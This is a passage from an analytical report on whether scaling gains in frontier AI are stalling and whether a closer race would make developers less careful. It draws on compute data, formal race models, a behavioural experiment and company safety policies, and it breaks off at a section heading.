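Models from the same developer also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for company and release period. By comparison, the most efficient major developer was only about 26 times as efficient, on average, as the least efficient. Some of the 41-fold spread must come from errors in the data, and some models specialise in other tasks. But if much of it is real, a company with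 good methods still can't be sure that its next model will use compute well.

When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to the analysis, compute mattered somewhat less to the best scores but was still the largest factor.

### Large models that disappointed

The closest thing to a stall so far was in 2025, when several companies trained unusually large models that never took the lead. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

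| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI | Leading model after the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 3.5 | 139.7 | o1 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | 139.1 | o1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 141.8 | o1 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 380 | 137.6 | o1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2 | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
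| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.1 | o3-pro |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 | GPT-5 |

#### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 used about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored almost 12 points more. That is less than 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, below the usual estimate of about 15, even though OpenAI also had two years of algorithmic improvements to draw on. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

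OpenAI's reasoning models kept it in first place for most of the next five months. In August it raised the record with GPT-5, another reasoning model, which used only about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.5. OpenAI chose a smaller model partly because it was short of chips. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain GPT-5. You estimated that this would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and reasoning offered similar gains for much less compute.

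#### Grok 3 and Grok 4

A lack of scale clearly doesn't explain xAI's lower scores. Grok 3 used about ten times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later, but scored almost three points lower. It also scored slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1, which used a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. A smaller version, Grok 3 mini, scored 141.1 when it reasoned at length before answering, two points more than the version of Grok 3 in the table.

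Grok 4 did much better, but only matched o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in April. GPT-5 beat it four weeks later with less than a seventh of the compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried brute force. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said. Estimates of Grok 4's compute range from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, but even the lowest is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

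The two Grok models are better evidence against relying on one huge training run than against the value of having a lot of compute overall. xAI had the largest single supercomputer known to Epoch AI in 2025, but that December it used less total compute than any of the other four large American developers. It therefore had less compute for experiments that might have made its large runs more efficient.

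#### Llama 4 Behemoth

Behemoth was the largest model in Meta's Llama 4 family. According to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning it as an open-weight model and developing a closed one instead. An unreleased model has no independent test results, so Behemoth is weaker evidence about returns to compute than GPT-4.5 or the Grok models.

The smaller Llama 4 models that Meta released were disappointing too. Maverick scored no higher on the ECI than DeepSeek-V3, which was more than three months older, and 12 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training it took slightly less compute than training DeepSeek-V3, so its low score does not show that scaling had failed. But Meta could afford far more compute than DeepSeek and had not produced a better model. Google led at the time, and OpenAI overtook Google 11 days after Maverick's release.

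### Larger models return

Transformer argued in 2025 that the retreat from very large pretraining runs was temporary. It said that companies needed time to build bigger data centres, and that the cheap gains from reasoning would run out as its costs rose. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

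Among models whose size is public, Chinese models showed the clearest return to scale in 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 17 points more than DeepSeek-V3 and used about three times as much training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the extra compute would account for only about 7 of the 17. Most of the rest presumably came from reasoning, better data and better algorithms.

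The advantage of a large run can also disappear quickly. Nine months after Grok 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7, which beat Grok 4's score by more than two points with about a fiftieth of the compute. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was more than 11 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### How far the four views survive

The view that the largest spender would lead fits OpenAI's record from late 2024 to mid-2026, since OpenAI probably used the most compute for much of that time. It fits 2026 less well, because Anthropic caught up with a smaller budget. The Grok models are evidence against any version of the view based only on training runs. Total compute is still a good guide to who can compete. In Epoch AI's data, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place since March 2023, and all three are among the largest users of compute.

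The catch-up view is right about ratings and ordinary tasks, where followers have come much closer to the leaders. It has less support on long, hard tasks, and Chinese and open-weight models still lag. This evidence doesn't refute the view, because it mainly predicts what happens after the leader stops improving, and the leaders have kept improving.

Reasoning models are good evidence that a new idea can matter more than a larger training run, but OpenAI had plenty of compute as well as the idea. DeepSeek reached Grok 3's level with very little compute but did not take the lead, and neither has any of the new research companies. A small firm could still take the lead through a breakthrough, but none has yet done so with modern language models.

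Capability scores can't show whether cash, chips and customers would decide who would lead if scaling stalled, because investors were still funding almost every developer. Meta's recovery does offer some support for the importance of cash. A year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6, just over three points behind the leader. A company that depended on investors might not have survived a failure as large as Llama 4, but Meta could pay for a new team and try again.

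## Whether a closer race makes developers less careful: what the models say

If followers caught up during a stall, several developers would have almost equally good models. On one view, this would make them all less careful, because a company in second place might take the lead by skipping a few weeks of testing. On the opposite view, a stall would reduce the pressure to rush, because being first is worth less when each new model is only slightly better than the last. Safety researchers would also have more time to understand existing models.

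Economists and other researchers have built mathematical models of AI races that bear on both arguments, but none includes a stall in scaling. The models vary the size of the lead, the value of winning, the speed of safety research and the number of competitors, all of which a stall could change. The effects of a stall must therefore mostly be inferred from their results, although a few models address closely related questions.

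### A narrow lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

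Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader's safety then depends on what would tempt the second team to overtake:

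1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s.
3. Overtaking pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which means that s is greater than Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 1, the leader can keep all its precautions, and the second team could not win even by dropping all of its own. The table shows the chance of disaster for smaller leads.

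| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster, enmity of 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

In this model a narrow lead is very dangerous, and better relations between the teams do little to reduce that danger. Halving the enmity between them cuts the chance of disaster by 40 percentage points when the lead is 0.4, but by only 10 percentage points when it is 0.1.

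The model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Taken literally, its formula implies that Anthropic and OpenAI would have taken almost no precautions in September 2026, when they were almost level. Yet OpenAI had moved its Astra model to more secure systems only weeks before. The model has a single finish line and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think those three influences explain why drug companies don't usually race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from being early. In established industries, companies bear more of the cost when a product fails.

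AI development may also be a continuing contest to stay ahead rather than a race with a finish line. Askell and colleagues expect the size of the lead to matter in this case too, because the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. They also expect close front-runners to find it harder to cooperate on safety, because each has more to gain by breaking an agreement. Both points support the worry that a stall in scaling would make developers less careful if it narrowed the lead, though neither is about a stall.

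#### More teams and more information

More competitors usually mean a narrower lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means capability matters more than taking risks. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five.

They also compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas with µ set at 2, which makes the largest possible capability gap between teams twice the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

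| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The chance of disaster rises with the number of teams in every row of the table. It also rises as teams learn more about capabilities, although with five teams it makes little difference whether they know their rivals' capabilities or only their own. A team that knows nothing about capabilities must set its precautions for an average situation, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk.

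One exception is that extra teams make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

If followers caught up during a stall, more developers would be near the front, and each could see from public benchmarks roughly where it stood. Both changes increase the danger in this model. If a stall instead drove out developers that depend on investors, the danger would fall because there would be fewer competitors.

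### A smaller prize

Being first to market may bring little advantage. Askell and colleagues point out that a later entrant can use the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulations. If the advantage of being first is weak or absent, they think a race to the bottom is less likely, because companies gain less from speed. This is close to the argument that a stall would ease competitive pressure, though they are discussing markets in general and devote their paper to the more pessimistic case.

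*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the value of being first in a model of three equal labs. Each lab gives a fixed 5 percent of its compute to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

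The labs use half their compute for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would use 0.06 percent of their compute for that research and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

The difference comes from how each lab weighs another month of delay. A lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a lab dislikes waiting. κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, the threshold is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent for each month. Under a common rule it is only 0.25 percent, because all the danger from extra speed is counted, instead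 of the third that a racing lab counts, and because no lab improves its chance of the prize when all of them speed up together.

Gan assumed the 75 percent and the 18 months, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them by judgement. He also assumed that racing labs would use half their compute for capability research, and set κ so that they would. Only the results for the common rule are outputs of the model, and they depend on these assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but for AI in general rather than a race at full speed. If the chance at full speed were below about 12 percent, no value of κ would produce the assumed race, because the labs would use more than half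 their compute for capability research even without a prize.

The model is more useful for comparing situations. The table shows how the race changes when the contest or the number of labs does.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
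| Three labs, a head start matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In the first row, arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5. Halving κ reduces this to about 1.6, and the labs slow down considerably. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter has almost the same effect, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If a stall left customers unable to tell developers' models apart, a head start would win fewer of them, and these results suggest the labs would race much less hard. The effect would be weaker in businesses such as trading and litigation, where customers would still pay for a tiny advantage.

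#### Slower growth in compute

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. In one check he lengthens this to 20 months, and removing the contest still closes 89 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 percent before. Because he also adjusts κ to keep the labs using half their compute for capability research, the check cannot show whether they would race less hard if compute grew more slowly.

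He also models a longer takeoff period, which would last 36 months at full speed. If κ stays the same, the labs use 33 percent of their compute for capability research and take 39 months. The chance of catastrophe is 66 percent instead of 75. Slower progress therefore makes the race a little less intense in his model. This is the closest the paper comes to modeling a stall, but compute still doubles every six months.

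#### When nobody can get ahead

Competitors can also be close because they share everything they learn. In one version of Gan's model, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can gain a head start, and each bears all the danger its own research adds, so the labs slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real developers share much less, since they publish with a delay and keep some research private. If they did publish everything immediately, foreign rivals would read it too.

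The competitors are close both in this case and in the narrow-lead case of Armstrong and colleagues, but the results are opposite. The second team can overcome a narrow lead by cutting its precautions, whereas extra speed wins nothing when everyone shares every finding. The danger of a close race therefore seems to depend on whether a developer can still pull well ahead of the others. If scaling stalled and no better method was in sight, a developer would gain little by rushing. But if developers believed that one secret discovery could restore a large lead, as Sutskever's view of research might encourage them to, being close together would give each a strong reason to hurry.

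### Time for safety research

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine whether firms would wait for safety research to catch up. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed, g, which is below full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the better firm's model is above the threshold. A pause does not remove this risk at once, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold reaches them.

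The firms can race, which means developing at full speed all the time. They can also pace, which means keeping their models level with the threshold. A firm that is ahead may first pause so that the other can catch up. Which of these is an equilibrium, a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan, depends on the risk of disaster:

- If the risk is below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
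- If it is between that value and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is higher still, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Risk is the hazard rate of a disaster, averaged in a particular way over a race.

In the middle range, the firms can become trapped in a race. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gains a short period of safety but loses the lead. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately.

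#### A stall in the same model

A simple way to add a stall is to lower the firms' top speed while the safety threshold keeps rising at its old rate. Fudenberg and Koh do not do this, but the results follow from their formulas. In the table, α is 2, β is 1 and the threshold rises at half the firms' original top speed. The risk is 0.4 whenever the better model is above the threshold by any amount.

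| Top speed of development | Pacing becomes possible at a risk of | Racing ends above a risk of | Outcome at a risk of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Pacing |

A 10 percent slowdown is enough to make pacing possible, and a slowdown of more than 30 percent rules out permanent racing. When development slows, a firm gains less by moving ahead of the threshold but takes the same risk.

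This encouraging result depends on the risk jumping to its full level as soon as a model passes the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold. In that case, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as full-speed development, because the firms' distance above the threshold grows so slowly that the danger of racing shrinks along with the benefit.

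With the values above and a discount rate of 3, racing is an equilibrium if the risk rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance. As the speed of safety research approaches full speed, this limit falls to 4 instead of zero. If a stall lowered the top speed almost to that of safety research, the limit would fall only to 5. Pacing is also an equilibrium when the risk rises by between about 3 and 5 per unit, so slower development would let the firms pace but would not ensure that they did.

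If scaling stalled completely, safety research would overtake AI capabilities, and the danger would end whatever the firms did. Fudenberg and Koh exclude this case by assuming that safety always advances more slowly than full-speed development. They also hold the speed of safety research fixed, but a real chip shortage would slow safety researchers too. Pacing works only if safety isn't too far behind at the start, because otherwise the firms would give up too much growth while they waited.

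Firms may also misjudge the danger. In this model, firms race when the risk is low, so a stall could make pacing harder if it convinced developers that their AI systems were less dangerous than they had thought.

#### Whether the fear of disaster slows firms down

A high risk discourages racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm can reduce it by slowing down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which the harm from a catastrophe cancels out when racers compare their options. The harm therefore doesn't restrain them, and they act mainly on the fear that a rival will get there first. This might describe a race in which a developer expects someone else to cause the catastrophe if it holds back. It is less convincing for two or three leading companies, since each can noticeably lower the danger by slowing down.

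Better safety research may also encourage faster development. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs didn't change their behavior. But the labs respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. With larger productivity gains, the faster race also cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Extra time for safety research would therefore still help, but by less than if the labs didn't speed up in response.

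### Hidden progress

Developers often use their best models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race for the whole delay before its rival finds out. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress.

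If the risk is high, the firms can sustain pacing regardless of the delay, and if it is low, they cannot sustain it at all. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough that the hidden lead isn't worth the race that follows. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside body such as METR follow their internal progress, because this would shorten the delay.

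Information about rivals therefore makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but increases the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. This is because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. Learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to lower it, and they can't later reward a rival's caution. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can slow down or speed up in response. AI companies release several models a year, so their situation is probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless they think the next breakthrough will decide the race.

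If scaling stalled and development slowed, a developer working in secret would gain a smaller lead in any given number of months. But if better methods mattered more than larger training runs, developers would have more reason to keep their methods secret, and rivals cannot see a method as easily as a new data centre. Rivals would find it very hard to match the pace of a company that followed SSI's original plan of releasing nothing until it had built superintelligence.

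### More rivals and less compute

Labs in Gan's model race harder when there are more of them, because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the common danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. This assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the total danger at a given pace. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may devote less compute to capability research as their number grows. The total chance of catastrophe still increases as the number of labs goes from one to five in all the cases Gan calculates.

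Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion when firms divide a fixed stock of resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In their model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

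They also find that each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm might as well compete and hope to win, because a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it had taken part.

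Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can make each firm safer, because it can put more into precautions as well as speed. If scarce chips caused a stall, two or three developers with less compute each might therefore do less safety work, and AGI could be more likely to be dangerous even though it would arrive later. With many developers, the same shortage could make AGI safer. The point about a stall is an inference from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, since they don't model a halt in compute growth.

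### Whether restraint spreads

One careful developer does little good in Gan's model. If one of the three labs adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that would occur if all three labs followed the rule. A voluntary agreement to adopt the rule would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it provides for safety audits but lets each lab choose its speed.

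UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. If one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. An announcement alone isn't enough, because the company could change its mind when a rival got close.

Gan's formulas partly explain the disagreement. When the labs are almost level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, the other always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times that amount, and with five, more than 15 times. His main case has three labs and a prize of exactly three times that amount, so one lab slowing down slightly has no effect on the others. If a stall shrank the prize, all the labs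 would race less hard, but they might also be less inclined to follow one that slowed down.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, stress that companies can change these incentives. They list five conditions that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly:

- It trusts others to do the same.
- It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- It loses little if it cooperates and others don't.
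- It gains little by taking advantage of others' caution.
- It expects to do badly if nobody cooperates.

A small example shows how a stall might affect the third and fourth conditions. The table gives one company's payoffs, in invented units.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company cuts corners | 12 | 5 |

The company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so trust makes no difference. If a stall made a head start less valuable, reducing its payoff from 12 to 8, the company would do better by being careful as long as it was more than 60 percent sure that its rival would be careful too. If falling behind also did less harm, raising that payoff from 2 to 4, the company would need to be only a third sure. But a very close race could raise the payoff for cutting corners above 10 again, and the company would then do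 better by cutting corners however much it trusted its rival.

Askell and colleagues propose several ways to make cooperation on safety more likely, including joint research, more outside oversight and rewards for companies that meet common standards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also recommends that the leading labs coordinate their safety research, though they could still compete on everything else. Because the labs would deal with one another repeatedly, a company that cheated could expect its rivals to retaliate, which makes cooperation easier than in a single contest.

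These arguments concern incentives, and Askell and colleagues do not estimate the size of the effects. They point to other industries where competitors have tried to cooperate on safety. American nuclear power companies set up an organisation that inspects plants and shares good practice, and it has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry. One likely reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor it and punish companies that fall short.

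## How leaders and followers have treated safety and release dates

In some formal models, a developer just behind the leader has the strongest reason to cut its precautions. There is much less evidence about how people and companies behave in that position. One recent experiment put volunteers in a simple race, and AI companies have provided a few real cases since 2025.

### An experiment on falling behind

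*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 units and safe development earned 1; against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 and safe development earned 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had moved further won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied.

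Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Where the maximum was 60 percent, a player who chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent risk.

The table shows what these rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

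| Maximum risk | Expected payoff if both are always safe | Payoff for a player who takes one unsafe step against a safe rival | Expected payoff if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

A player who takes one unsafe step wins the whole prize instead of half, so players are strongly tempted to take one at every level of risk. But at the two higher levels, both players do far worse if they race all the way than if they are both careful.

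Fernández Domingos and Han made two main predictions before collecting their data, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no difference. They also expected people who took more risk in a separate gambling task to choose unsafe development more often, which didn't happen either. They added the 10 percent group later. Its members chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the others, but the difference was not significant in the main regressions. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of this effect, but the statistics and the discussion agree on it.)

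The claim about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The effect of a player's position depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The table shows sums of the coefficients from the fullest version of the analysis.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | 26% lower |
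| Player safe, rival unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 19% higher |
| Both players unsafe | 23% higher |

Falling behind therefore made players less careful mainly when both players had just been careful. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. In simpler analyses that ignore the combinations in the table, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to take unsafe steps, but not significantly so. This may be because unsafe steps put players ahead.

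The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the player's position did. In one of the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. But in the analysis planned in advance, which accounted for some pairs being more cautious overall than others, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor position (p = 0.064) was quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were careless throughout.

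Every pair faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show whether a closer race makes people less careful. Players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt rivals and the public. The results suggest that carelessness may spread from one competitor to another, but they only weakly support the paper's title.

### Signs of haste in 2025

The table lists the main cases from the companies' record, with the developer that stood first on the ECI at the time.

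| Date | What happened | First on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | Google |
| April 2025 | Reports described shorter testing at OpenAI, which also revised its safety framework | Google, until 16 April |
| July 2025 | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | OpenAI declared a "code red" after Gemini 3 | Google, until 11 December |
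| February 2026 | Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend on competitors | OpenAI, by less than half a point |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some of its training | Anthropic, by less than a point |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused again, and Meta disclosed a delay | OpenAI and Anthropic were close together |

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, after previously allowing months. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months to do so. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The report appeared while Google was briefly ahead, but the change had probably begun earlier, when OpenAI was leading.

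A few days later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it applies to models with dangerous abilities. Under the new version, it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Google described the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. xAI published Grok 4's model card in August 2025, the month after release. Google was ahead when it published late and xAI was behind, so these cases don't show that followers are less careful than leaders.

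OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 shows how quickly losing the lead can change a company's priorities. In December 2025 Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put other projects on hold. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and regained first place. This is evidence of urgency, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any safety tests.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable from one another" and finds that frontier labs are disclosing less. Close competition may be making companies less open about safety, or they may just be trying to stop rivals from copying their methods.

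### Anthropic's condition for a pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company rewrote it in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it commits itself to delaying development or deployment in two situations:

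- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as long as necessary to get one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

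Anthropic also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if this would take no more effort or money, but not necessarily to delay for it.

A single close competitor with weak safeguards releases Anthropic from both commitments to delay, because Anthropic then has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are careful. The policy therefore requires the least delay in the kind of race that worries safety researchers most.

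#### What a shrinking lead would mean

Anthropic does not define a significant lead in months or points. Suppose it means more than three months, that Anthropic makes no progress during a pause, and that its nearest competitor keeps going. The table shows how much of a four-month safety project Anthropic could finish before the commitment lapsed.

| Lead at the start | Longest pause required | Share of the project finished |
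|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months, if the work took that long | All |
| 6 months | 3 months | Three quarters |
| 4 months | 1 month | A quarter |
| 3 months or less | None | None |

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 ECI points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. On the same assumption, the policy would not have required a pause. The next company was at least five points behind, a gap of about four months. If OpenAI had not existed, Anthropic might have had to pause for a little over a month.

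These figures cover only models that Epoch AI had scored, but the commitment also depends on what competitors are about to develop. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close. Such evidence would be hard to get if competitors kept their best models private, so the commitment is less likely to apply when Anthropic knows less about them.

If followers caught up during a stall, the commitment would disappear. But if every company progressed half as fast and kept its place, a five-point lead would amount to almost nine months, and Anthropic would have more time for a pause.

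A stall might also prevent any model from counting as highly capable. The February policy defines such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not researchers' productivity, and revised the threshold again in July. According to the changelog in the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if AI tools had made it much faster than it would have been without them.

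During a stall, AI could take over much of the research and still do no more than offset the slowdown. Anthropic might then have a long lead and an extremely useful AI researcher without having to pause under this commitment.

#### Duties that do not depend on a lead

Anthropic would still have other obligations. It promises to keep safeguards meant to prevent its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create similar risks anyway, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company must also explain how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

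The policy sets only a minimum. Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the July version commits it to "strongly consider" pausing when that would make its models safer.

#### The argument over the change

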